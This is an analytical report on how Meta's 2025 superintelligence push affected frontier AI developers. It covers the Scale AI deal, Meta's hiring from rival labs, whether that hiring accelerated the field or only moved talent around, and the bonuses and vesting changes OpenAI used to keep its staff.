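# How Meta's superintelligence push affected competition among frontier AI developers

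## What Meta did in 2025 and what is in dispute

Meta rebuilt its artificial intelligence (AI) work in the summer of 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a firm that prepares data for training AI models, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It also tried to recruit researchers from rival companies with pay offers that reportedly reached nine figures. On 30 June it moved its AI teams into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), led by Wang. A month later it told investors to expect another large rise in data-centre spending in 2026. These steps make up the company's push for superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, defined superintelligence in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way".

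The push's effect on other companies is less clear. Meta was trying to catch up with a small group of frontier developers (also called frontier labs), companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. One account is that Meta's spending forced all of them to move faster, and another is that it moved researchers and money among firms whose combined progress stayed about the same. The difference matters for safety because developers that rush have less time to check their models.

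### The frontier in early 2025 and Meta's place in it

The frontier was crowded before Meta spent anything on the push. *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the "big 5 US labs" and places Nvidia, Amazon, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba close to them. OpenAI still led, but by a shrinking margin, and the labs typically released a new top model every three months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores many developers' models on one scale. One model each from DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, all from the first half of 2025, scored within about one point of each other, at around 141.

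The phrase "new entrant" needs care because Meta is among the five. *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) traces the company's AI research to 2013, when computer scientist Yann LeCun founded its laboratory FAIR (Fundamental AI Research). After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Zuckerberg reorganised the whole company around generative AI, and Meta's openly released Llama models were a success in 2023 and 2024.

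Llama 4's April 2025 release went badly. Much of the trouble came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Llama 4 entry that did so well there was a special version tuned to please voters. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta "should have made it clearer". When they ranked the version available to developers, it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, and most of the models above it had been out for some time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the leaderboard, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in March alone, while Google, the next most active company, had tested 10. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president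 for generative AI, said the cheating allegations were "simply not true", as Neowin reported in *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. But LeCun, after deciding to leave Meta, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

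Llama 4 Maverick was probably less weak than the scandal suggests. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, it scored close behind DeepSeek V3, the best non-reasoning model. But non-reasoning models were going out of date. By then the top scores all belonged to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek each had at least one, but Meta had none, as Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025) noted in early July.

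The largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, was also late. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta had pushed the release from June to "fall or later" because engineers could not improve the model enough. Senior executives reportedly blamed the Llama team. Staff were also leaving Meta. Boris Cherny, for example, had gone to Anthropic the year before and created its coding tool, Claude Code.

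Meta was a long-standing developer that had fallen behind. In June, it changed how much it was willing to pay to catch up and whom it wanted to do the work.

### From the Scale AI deal to Meta Superintelligence Labs

LeCun, a well-placed critic, ties the push directly to Llama 4. He says Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the entire generative AI organisation. His account fits the order of events, but he gave it as he was leaving to launch his own start-up, and he has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

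Meta began recruiting before it announced anything. Zuckerberg later wrote to staff that he had spent "the past few months" meeting people at other labs and start-ups. Meta also tried to buy Perplexity, an AI start-up, and Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, but both turned it down. *Meta in talks for Scale AI investment that could top $10 billion* (Carnevali, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2025) broke the news of the Scale talks on 8 June. Two days later, Goldman reported that Meta was planning a superintelligence lab under Wang and had made seven-to-nine-figure offers to dozens of researchers.

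Scale announced the deal on 12 June. O'Brien (2025) gives the most widely used price, $14.3 billion, while Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), put the investment at $14.35 billion and the value of the whole company at over $29 billion. The shares carry no votes, according to Axios (2025). Meta (2025) booked $13.79 billion of the price as an equity investment in its quarterly filing, on the ground that it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and only a handful of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to follow him to Meta.

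Scale passed the proceeds of the deal on to its shareholders and to staff with vested equity, meaning shares they already owned, so the largest single payment in Meta's push did not directly pay for chips or experiments. In return, Meta got a new head of AI, a few of his colleagues and a closer relationship with a supplier that also served Google and OpenAI. Microsoft had already used a similar arrangement to hire the leaders of the start-up Inflection, as had Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. Goldman notes that competition regulators find such deals harder to block because they are not full acquisitions.

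On 27 June Meta signed four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2025). On 30 June Zuckerberg sent the memo that founded MSL. The new unit combined the Llama teams, the AI product teams and FAIR with a new, small laboratory for the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. The memo named eleven other recruits, most of whom had built models at OpenAI, and set a goal to "get to the frontier in the next year or so".

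*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* records that Meta kept hiring through July amid reports of pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years, which a Meta spokesperson called false. By the earnings call on 30 July, Zhao was chief scientist. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang led another reorganisation in August. The Muse models followed in 2026.

Zuckerberg gave investors two reasons for the push. He said the people who expected AI to advance fastest had repeatedly been right, so Meta should plan on their assumptions. He had also come to believe that frontier research goes best in the smallest group "that can hold the whole thing in their head". The second reason helps explain why Meta spent enormous sums on very few people. If he was right about small groups, losing a few researchers could also hurt the labs they left.

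### Speeding up or moving around

Acceleration here means that the total pace of frontier AI development across all companies is faster than it would have been without Meta's push. Reallocation means that people, money or equipment move from one company to another while the total pace stays about the same.

When one AI developer offers large bonuses to hire its rivals' researchers, and the rivals raise pay to keep the rest, everyone's pay can rise without any increase in the number of researchers or the work they do. This reallocates talent among developers. It would accelerate progress if the hiring company had computing capacity it lacked the staff to use, or if higher pay drew new people into the field. Zuckerberg's pitch was partly about computing capacity: he told recruits they would get "unparalleled compute" for training and running models. A researcher who can run more experiments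 at Meta than at OpenAI may add to total progress by moving, but breaking up a team that worked well may reduce it.

Race pressure is the incentive a developer has to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival may reach the same capabilities first. It can rise even when AI development as a whole does not speed up. For example, a developer that loses researchers to a rival may skip safety tests to keep to its release schedule.

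All of this depends on what would have happened without the push, which nobody can observe. It is easy to choose the wrong comparison here. Since Meta was an established developer, the right one is a world in which it carried on with Llama under its old management. It would still have spent very heavily. In May, before news of the Scale talks broke, it was already planning capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and AI chips) of up to $72 billion for 2025, and in July it left that ceiling unchanged. Some of the researchers who joined MSL would presumably have changed jobs anyway.

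### Four tests for the evidence

Rival developers changed a good deal in the second half of 2025 and in 2026, but many of the changes had nothing to do with Meta. Four questions help identify the ones that did.

A rival's change can be a response to Meta's move only if it came afterwards, and this test rules out more than might be expected. On the day Zuckerberg founded MSL, Goldman (2025) observed in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that OpenAI had already stated its intention to invest $500 billion with partners in its Stargate data centres, so the new unit cannot be the reason for that plan. The starting date of Meta's move needs some care, though, because researchers had offers from Meta by early June at the latest, and a pay rise in the middle of that month could well be a response to them.

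Pay for AI specialists had already been rising for a decade by 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* gives staffing costs of about $345,000 per employee at DeepMind around 2014, top compensation of $500,000 by 2017, and packages above $700,000 for top engineers around 2023. These figures mix an average with maximums, so they show only a rough trend. A rise in 2025 is evidence of Meta's influence only to the extent that it exceeds that trend.

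OpenAI came close to naming Meta as a reason for its actions. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, likened the departures to someone "breaking into our home", and the company said it was recalibrating pay. That is good evidence of motive, even though Chen had an interest in rallying the staff who remained. A rival's motive is harder to judge when it says nothing, because few companies like to admit that a competitor forced them to act.

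The hardest of the four questions is whether a common cause, most obviously demand for AI, explains both the rival's change and Meta's. In the week that Zuckerberg unveiled MSL, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that OpenAI had reached $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, up from $5.5 billion the year before, and that Anthropic's revenue was running at $4 billion a year, almost four times its January rate. Technology investors told Axios that the return on AI spending had been in doubt until very recently but no longer was. Every developer with access to money then had reason to spend more, and Meta's push may itself have been a response to the same good news. A rival's decision can follow Meta's, exceed the existing trend and even mention Meta, yet the boom can still account for most of its size. A narrow change, such as a special bonus for a team that Meta had just recruited from,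 is much easier to attribute to Meta than a bigger data-centre budget.

### The two rival answers

Those who think Meta's push accelerated the field argue that it brought new money and a new deadline. Goldman wrote on 30 June that Meta's moves had "instantly changed the reality for everyone else in the game", above all for start-ups without Meta's resources. On this view, rivals had to pay more, raise more money and release sooner, while the people who joined Meta got more computing power than they had in their previous jobs.

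Those who see the hiring as a reallocation of talent reply that the number of people able to do this work barely changed in 2025, so most of the people Meta gained came from other laboratories. Axios credited Zuckerberg with resetting the market for AI talent, but also described the hiring spree as partly a continuation of a recruiting war in which OpenAI had already offered very large pay packages. On this view, the leading developers were already moving as fast as money, chips and demand allowed, and would have reached much the same place at much the same time without Meta's push.

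## Which researchers moved, and what their moves changed

Most of the people Meta recruited in 2025 came from other leading laboratories. The fullest count comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by To Vima, that Meta had signed more than 50 researchers and engineers by mid-August, when it paused hiring. More than 20 came from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic. That leaves roughly ten others, most of them probably from Scale AI. Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* reported that at least six Scale researchers had announced moves to Meta, which was hiring heavily from Scale for its safety and evaluations team.

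Earlier tallies are smaller but show a similar pattern. Among the eleven recruits in Zuckerberg's founding memo, Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. A list of 44 team members circulated on X in July. NDTV reported that 40% of them came from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from Scale, which is about 18, nine and seven people.

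Some of the researchers Meta hired already changed jobs often, and counting them by their last employer hides how recently they had moved. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who ran OpenAI's Zurich office, are counted as OpenAI's losses, but they had worked there for only about half a year after leaving Google DeepMind in December 2024. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counts Johan Schalkwyk, a speech-recognition specialist, as Google's loss, while Jackson counts him as Sesame's, because he had worked at both.

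### Fifty people in a field of thousands

Meta's rivals lost a small share of their research staff. OpenAI gave retention bonuses to over 1,000 researchers and engineers that summer, according to People Matters, so the 20 or so who went to Meta were about 2% of that group. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026, and found that hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If the workforce grew at the same rate, it had about 17,000 people in the summer of 2025, and Meta's 50 recruits were 0.3% of them.

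Rivals could also replace that many people quickly. Zeki estimates the growth of OpenAI's research and engineering staff at roughly 97% a year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 researchers would add 20 in little more than a week.

Meta chose its targets on the belief that a few researchers matter far more than the rest, which would make headcount a poor guide to what the moves changed. Shengjia Zhao had helped build the original ChatGPT. Trapit Bansal had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series. Jack Rae had been a technical lead at Google for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Ruoming Pang had run the group that built Apple's own models. One of the DeepMind recruits had contributed to Google's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Business Insider.

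Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his researchers that Meta had hired "a few great people for sure" but had gone "quite far down their list", Axios reported. Altman was trying to stop more of them from leaving, so his assessment of those who left is weak evidence of their ability. But he was right that many people had refused Meta's offers.

### Refusals, early exits and returns

Some of those who turned Meta down said that money was not enough. AI workers told Field (2025), in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, that they and their peers wanted an employer who shared their values, whether those were AI safety or building the technology as fast as possible. Axios, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Meta's weak record in generative AI also put people off. Ilya Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence, but Meta still hired its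 chief executive, Daniel Gross.

Reports of a mass walkout in August 2025 were exaggerated. Most of the new researchers worked in TBD Lab, the small team inside MSL that trains the largest models. A Meta spokesperson told Field that only one active member, Ethan Knight, had left, after less than a month. Press reports had named two others, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, but neither had started a role in TBD Lab. Verma, formerly of OpenAI, went through Meta's onboarding but did not turn up for his first day, according to the *Financial Times* article *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*.

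Meta nearly lost Zhao, which would have been much more damaging. The same article reports that he signed papers to return to OpenAI before Meta made him chief scientist of the superintelligence group. Meta announced the appointment in late July (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). It was probably also meant to keep him, though it looked like a simple promotion at the time.

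Meta's existing staff left too. Chaya Nayak, a director of product management for generative AI, went to OpenAI. At least three members of AGI Foundations, the team behind the recent Llama models, said internally that they were leaving around 15 August, according to the *Journal*. Employees gained ownership of shares Meta had promised them on that date, and Meta was dissolving the team in the same weeks. Either could explain the timing. Joelle Pineau, who led the research laboratory FAIR, had left in May, before the Scale talks became public, so her exit is weak evidence of how existing staff felt about the newcomers. Yann LeCun's departure to found a start-up is easier to connect with the push, given his open criticism of it.

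People continued to move both to and from Meta in 2026. Pang left for OpenAI in February after about seven months in charge of AI infrastructure at MSL, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. Two months later, three of OpenAI's computing leaders, Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, left for Meta. They had helped plan OpenAI's Stargate data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). There is no public count of how many of Meta's 50 recruits from 2025 are still there.

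In late June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the co-founders of the AI safety start-up Virtue AI, along with some of their staff. Virtue AI had earlier worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had done AI security work with the US standards institute NIST. By early October Meta had let the group go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". According to Jeon (2026), of the Korean outlet iNews24, the spokesperson blamed a clash of working styles. Meta says that MSL continues to work on safety and alignment.

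### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, shows how researchers circulated among AI developers. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch turned down an enormous offer from Meta in the summer of 2025 but later joined Meta's TBD Lab. In September 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch was leaving Meta and had delayed his departure until the company launched its new Muse models and assistant. It was unclear why he left or whether he would stay in AI research.

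Luke Metz moved even more often, changing employers three times in about two years without adding to the number of researchers in the field. He left OpenAI in 2024 to join Murati, and OpenAI rehired him in early 2026. Seven months later he went to Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, confirmed the move and reported that Metz would report to Wang.

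Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July 2026, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She said that being a co-founder had harmed her health and that she wanted a narrower job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

Losing four founders was a serious blow to a company as young as Thinking Machines, far more so than losing 20 researchers was to OpenAI. Meta recruited Tulloch directly, but Metz and Weng went to OpenAI. Even if Meta had never made an offer, Murati would still have faced OpenAI, her former employer, which had more money and more chips and wanted its people back.

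### Retention and hiring by company

The retention rates that journalists usually quote for this contest predate it, so they cannot show any effect of Meta's push. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, reported that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It published these figures on 20 May 2025, almost three weeks before the first report of the Scale talks. The employees counted had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

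The retention rates are also a weak measure of researchers' loyalty. SignalFire drew them from self-reported LinkedIn profiles and included employees of every kind. Its Meta figure covers the whole company, since LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI unit separately. The next edition, SignalFire (2026), published in June, left out Meta's AI unit for the same reason and gave no new retention rates for individual laboratories.

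Zeki's data are more recent and cover only technical roles. They measure how many people join a company for each one who leaves.

| Company | Still there after two years (hired 2021 to early 2023) | Technical staff hired per departure, 2025 | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
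| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 | no figure |

A high ratio of hires to departures partly reflects growth. A company that doubles every year has many new employees and few who have been there long enough to want a change, so Anthropic's 22 hires per departure and Meta's 3 do not mean that Meta's researchers were seven times as likely to quit. The figures show that OpenAI hired far more technical staff than it lost in the year of Meta's campaign.

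DeepMind's position worsened. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left, but only two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 21% went to Meta, 25% to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan that cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft were one reason people left. They also mentioned low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others missed the open-ended research that DeepMind had given up to improve its Gemini models. Some of the most prominent people who left founded companies. Jeff Dean and three colleagues started Discovery Loop, and David Silver started Ineffable Intelligence, which investors have valued at $5.1 billion.

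Anthropic was hiring people from its rivals well before Meta's campaign. SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Many researchers at these labs would have had other options even without Meta's offers.

### What a move adds and takes away

To see whether a transfer speeds up the field, one has to add up its effects on both companies. The change in total output has four parts:

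change = gain at Meta − loss at the old company + replacement + shared know-how

Meta gains what the recruit produces there. The old company loses the recruit's work, and the departure may also disrupt colleagues, but the company gains the work of anyone it hires because of the vacancy. Other Meta staff may also produce more by using know-how they learn from the recruit, which the old company still has.

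A hypothetical researcher produces 10 units of progress a year at her laboratory. When she leaves for Meta, the laboratory loses those 10 units and another 3 because her team's project stalls. Her replacement restores 3 in the first year. At Meta, the researcher adds 1 unit by teaching her new colleagues. The result depends on how much she produces there herself.

| | Total falls | Total is flat | Total rises |
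|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at Meta | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Loss at the old company | −13 | −13 | −13 |
| Replacement | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shared know-how | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Change in total output** | **−3** | **0** | **7** |

In the first case, she spends months learning new software and working out who is in charge, and produces only 6 units. In the second, she does almost as well as before. In the third, Meta gives her far more computing capacity, so she can run experiments she would have had to wait for at her old laboratory.

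The third case depends on what Meta would otherwise have done with the chips. Suppose its existing staff would have used them to produce 8 units. Then her arrival adds only 8 of her 16, and the total falls by 1. After Llama 4, it is reasonable to think that stronger researchers could have produced more with Meta's computing capacity, which is the strongest reason to believe the hiring accelerated progress at all. Zuckerberg promised recruits more compute, and top researchers told Axios they care deeply about access to it. But neither Meta nor its rivals publish how much each researcher gets.

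The replacement term is easy to overstate. If OpenAI fills a vacancy with someone from DeepMind, the loss moves to DeepMind, and it keeps moving until a company hires from outside the frontier laboratories or leaves a post empty. Even an outside hire counts only if the company would not have hired that person anyway. OpenAI probably would have, because it was roughly doubling its technical staff every year and was probably taking nearly every strong candidate it could find. With no replacement, the flat case becomes a fall of 3 and the rise shrinks to 4.

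Moving researchers is most disruptive at the start, while the benefits of new colleagues and extra computing capacity take months to appear. Meta's own results fit this pattern. The company went through early research challenges and internal politics, but a year after Wang's arrival it had produced Muse Spark. *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (Ars Technica, 2026) calls this Meta's "most credible AI model yet". The transfers of 2025 therefore probably slowed the field slightly at first and may have helped it later.

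Either effect was probably modest. If each of Meta's 50 recruits was as productive as ten ordinary researchers, and everyone else in the field was ordinary, the recruits made up about 3% of the field's capacity. Leaving them idle for half a year would have reduced the field's output by about 1.5% of a year's work, and doubling their productivity would have added about 3% a year. The numbers are much larger if the best researchers are as productive as a hundred others, but in that case many researchers of that caliber also stayed where they were, which lowers the recruits' share again.

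### Know-how in two places

Shared know-how differs from the other terms because Meta can gain it without the researcher's former employer losing anything. A researcher who has trained a frontier model knows which methods failed and which problems appear only in very large training runs. Colleagues who stay behind know this too, so both companies can then avoid the same mistakes.

Hiring became a more important route for this knowledge as companies published less. According to Nolan, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers to keep competitors from benefiting. Companies can withhold papers more easily than they can stop researchers from changing jobs. Apple is testing the legal limits in a lawsuit against OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees. Apple alleges that OpenAI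 used internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios.

At Meta, the clearest likely effect of the hires was on reasoning models. The company had none when the push began, and it then hired several people who had built them at OpenAI, including Bansal and Zhao. Their experience very likely saved Meta time, but it is hard to tell how much, because Meta could also have learned a good deal from the method for training a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published in January 2025.

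Knowledge of this kind helps a company that is behind more than it helps the field advance. If Meta learns in 2026 what OpenAI knew in 2025, one more developer can build a competitive model, but the best model in the world does not improve. The frontier moves only if the new team later combines that knowledge with ideas the old laboratory did not have. Knowledge moved in both directions. Pang took seven months of experience with Meta's infrastructure to OpenAI, and Metz joined Meta after working at two of its competitors.

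### Whether rivals' projects suffered

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer delayed or cancelled a model because its researchers had gone to Meta. OpenAI, which lost the most people, released GPT-5 in August 2025, within weeks of the main departures.

Apple is the closest example of a company whose plans were affected by losing researchers to Meta, although it was not a frontier developer. When Ruoming Pang left for Meta in July 2025, Apple was considering both his group's models and another company's model for a new version of Siri. Fortune (2025) called his exit the most significant from Apple's AI ranks since Apple began work on Apple Intelligence, and reported that several of his engineers also planned to leave, for Meta or elsewhere. In January 2026, Apple announced that it would base its models on Google's Gemini. The departures may have made that choice easier. But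 Apple had postponed the new Siri in March 2025 and was already considering outside models before Pang left, so Meta cannot have caused the original delay.

Of the 29 DeepMind researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 have left the company since the paper was published. Meta seems to have played a small part in these departures. The best-known of the 13, John Jumper, went to Anthropic, and two more followed him there. DeepMind had itself reassigned most of the 29 to other projects, including Gemini.

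Zeki also describes a net loss of expertise in language and multimodal models at DeepMind, because 19.2% of those who left in the past year specialised in these areas, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. This lowers the specialists' share of staff but not necessarily their number. With two people arriving for each one who left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The newcomers may have been less experienced, and losing a few experts can delay a project by weeks. Companies seldom announce delays that short, so some could have happened without becoming public.

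## How rival developers tried to keep their staff

OpenAI lost more researchers to Meta than any other company did, and its leaders reacted quickly. Quartz reported that Meta recruited four senior OpenAI researchers within about a week in late June 2025. In response, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a Slack message obtained by *Wired* that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". *'I'll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025) dates the message to 28 June.

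Chen said that he, Sam Altman and other leaders were working "around the clock to talk to those with offers", according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. OpenAI was reviewing pay and planning new incentives for its best people, but Chen would not keep anyone "at the price of fairness to others". Seven other executives added their own messages. One told staff to turn away recruiters who made "exploding offers", which lapse unless accepted quickly.

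OpenAI had probably started making counter-offers before Chen wrote. In June, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told Meta employees that Altman was "countering all these offers" and so creating a small market for a few very senior people. Digitpatrox's *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*, a repost of a Verge article, reports his remarks. Bosworth was rebutting Altman's complaints about $100 million bonuses, so he had a motive to make OpenAI look as aggressive as Meta. Chen's message supports his claim, though, because Chen assured staff that leadership had not been "sitting idly by".

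OpenAI closed most of its operations for the following week. According to The Decoder, product manager Adam Goldberg said the company had planned the break, and some employees had been working up to 80 hours a week. Another executive warned that Meta would use the week to press people into deciding "fast and in isolation". Goldberg's explanation is more convincing than Gizmodo's description of the closure as "a strategic retreat" in a war for talent, because a company improvising a defense against recruiters would be unlikely to send its staff home, where colleagues could not talk them out of leaving.

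Altman called Meta's conduct "somewhat distasteful" and predicted that its methods would cause deep cultural problems there, according to Windows Central. He played down the quality of the people who had left. At least one of his researchers, Cheng Lu, disagreed and called the departure of the four a "huge loss" in a post that Lu later deleted.

Chen also thought OpenAI had become too absorbed in product cycles and in keeping pace with competitors. He wanted it to refocus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He wrote that AGI was the "main quest" and skirmishes with Meta were "the side quest". The departures clearly alarmed him, but he was not asking staff to release products sooner in response.

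### The August award

On 6 August, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and software engineers in several groups, including applied engineering, scaling and safety. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI gives some employees a ‘special’ multimillion-dollar bonus*, also a repost from The Verge, reports that the most sought-after researchers would get mid-single-digit millions of dollars and engineers would get hundreds of thousands on average, paid quarterly over two years in shares, cash or a mixture. About 1,000 people qualified, roughly a third of the full-time workforce, and OpenAI had never offered such a payout to so many employees.

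The instalments gave people a reason to stay. A researcher with a $5 million award would get $625,000 a quarter, and one who left after six months would presumably lose the other six payments, worth $3.75 million. A rival such as Meta could still hire that researcher by covering the loss, but the award made doing so more expensive. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta was already compensating recruits for shares they gave up by leaving their old employers.

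OpenAI's bonuses went only to technical staff and started in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Information's original report, which is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Pays Bonuses Ranging Up To Millions of Dollars To 1,000 Researchers*. About two-thirds of the company got nothing. Many articles and posts wrongly reported that every employee received $1.5 million.

The total cost also makes the rumor implausible. Paying $1.5 million to each of about 3,000 employees would have cost $4.5 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's stock-based compensation for all of 2024, which The Information put at $4.4 billion. Giving 100 top researchers $5 million each and 900 engineers $300,000 each would instead have cost about $770 million. The average stock pay per OpenAI employee in 2025 was in fact $1.5 million, but Fortune (2026) covered that figure separately.

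Altman attributed the award to "movement in the market" and did not name Meta. But he reminded staff that OpenAI had said "a few weeks ago" that it was looking at technical pay. That fits Chen's June promise, which was explicitly about people with offers from Meta. The Information also reported that OpenAI had signalled pay rises for some employees after Meta recruited from its staff. However, other companies were also recruiting from OpenAI. The Verge's sources said xAI was making aggressive offers to OpenAI's best people, and Mira Murati had recently hired several of its technical leaders for Thinking Machines Lab.

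Chen sounded much more relaxed by December. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* that Chen told the journalist Ashlee Vance that Meta had pursued half of Chen's direct reports and all of them had declined. Zuckerberg had delivered homemade soup to researchers he wanted to hire. Chen said he had since begun delivering restaurant soup to his own recruits, including people he hoped to hire from Meta.

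As a rival, Chen had good reason to make Meta's campaign look like a failure. If he was counting only the people who reported to him in December, his account may also leave out those who had already left for Meta. Still, his claim is compatible with OpenAI's known losses, since most of those who left could have worked further down the organisation.

### Ending the vesting cliff

OpenAI also changed when new employees receive their shares. Technology companies usually promise new employees shares that vest, or become theirs, over four years. A vesting cliff is the time an employee must stay before any shares vest. Under the standard 12-month cliff, an employee gets nothing until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the shares vest at once.

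OpenAI cut its vesting cliff for new hires from 12 months to six in April 2025, two months before news of Meta's campaign broke. In December it told staff that it was removing the cliff (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). The table shows the effect on a hypothetical employee with $4 million in shares that vest monthly after any cliff.

| Employee leaves after | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
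|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 9 months | $0 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 12 months | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Removing the vesting cliff was mainly a way for OpenAI to recruit. A cliff gives employees a financial reason to stay only during their first months, so it did not help OpenAI keep longtime researchers who had offers from Meta. Removing it also lets new employees leave early with less financial loss. But it makes joining less risky for someone at Google who would give up unvested shares there, because the new shares start to vest immediately.

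Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gave staff a different reason, saying the change would encourage new employees to take risks without fear of losing their job before they received any shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Both reasons could be true, but Peter Walker, who studies startup pay at the share-management company Carta, thought competition was the main one. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025), he argued that OpenAI must have decided that missing a strong candidate was a bigger risk than having someone leave after six months with a lot of money. He expected few startups to copy the change.

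### Bonuses before Meta's push

OpenAI was paying people to turn down rivals well before Meta's campaign became public. On 21 May 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI had offered a few top researchers interested in joining Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's start-up, retention bonuses of $2 million and at least $20 million in additional equity. Some had to stay only a year to collect the full bonus. Others with offers from Eleven Labs, which makes AI voice software, got at least $1 million to stay. Kuwait Times carried the report as *OpenAI, Google and xAI battle for superstar AI talent*.

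These packages gave their recipients more than the August award did. The award was new because it covered a third of the company, including many people without outside offers.

Apparently in late 2023, Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that OpenAI was already giving junior employees raises so that rivals would not tempt them away. The company was also promising some recruits $5 million to $10 million a year, mostly in shares.

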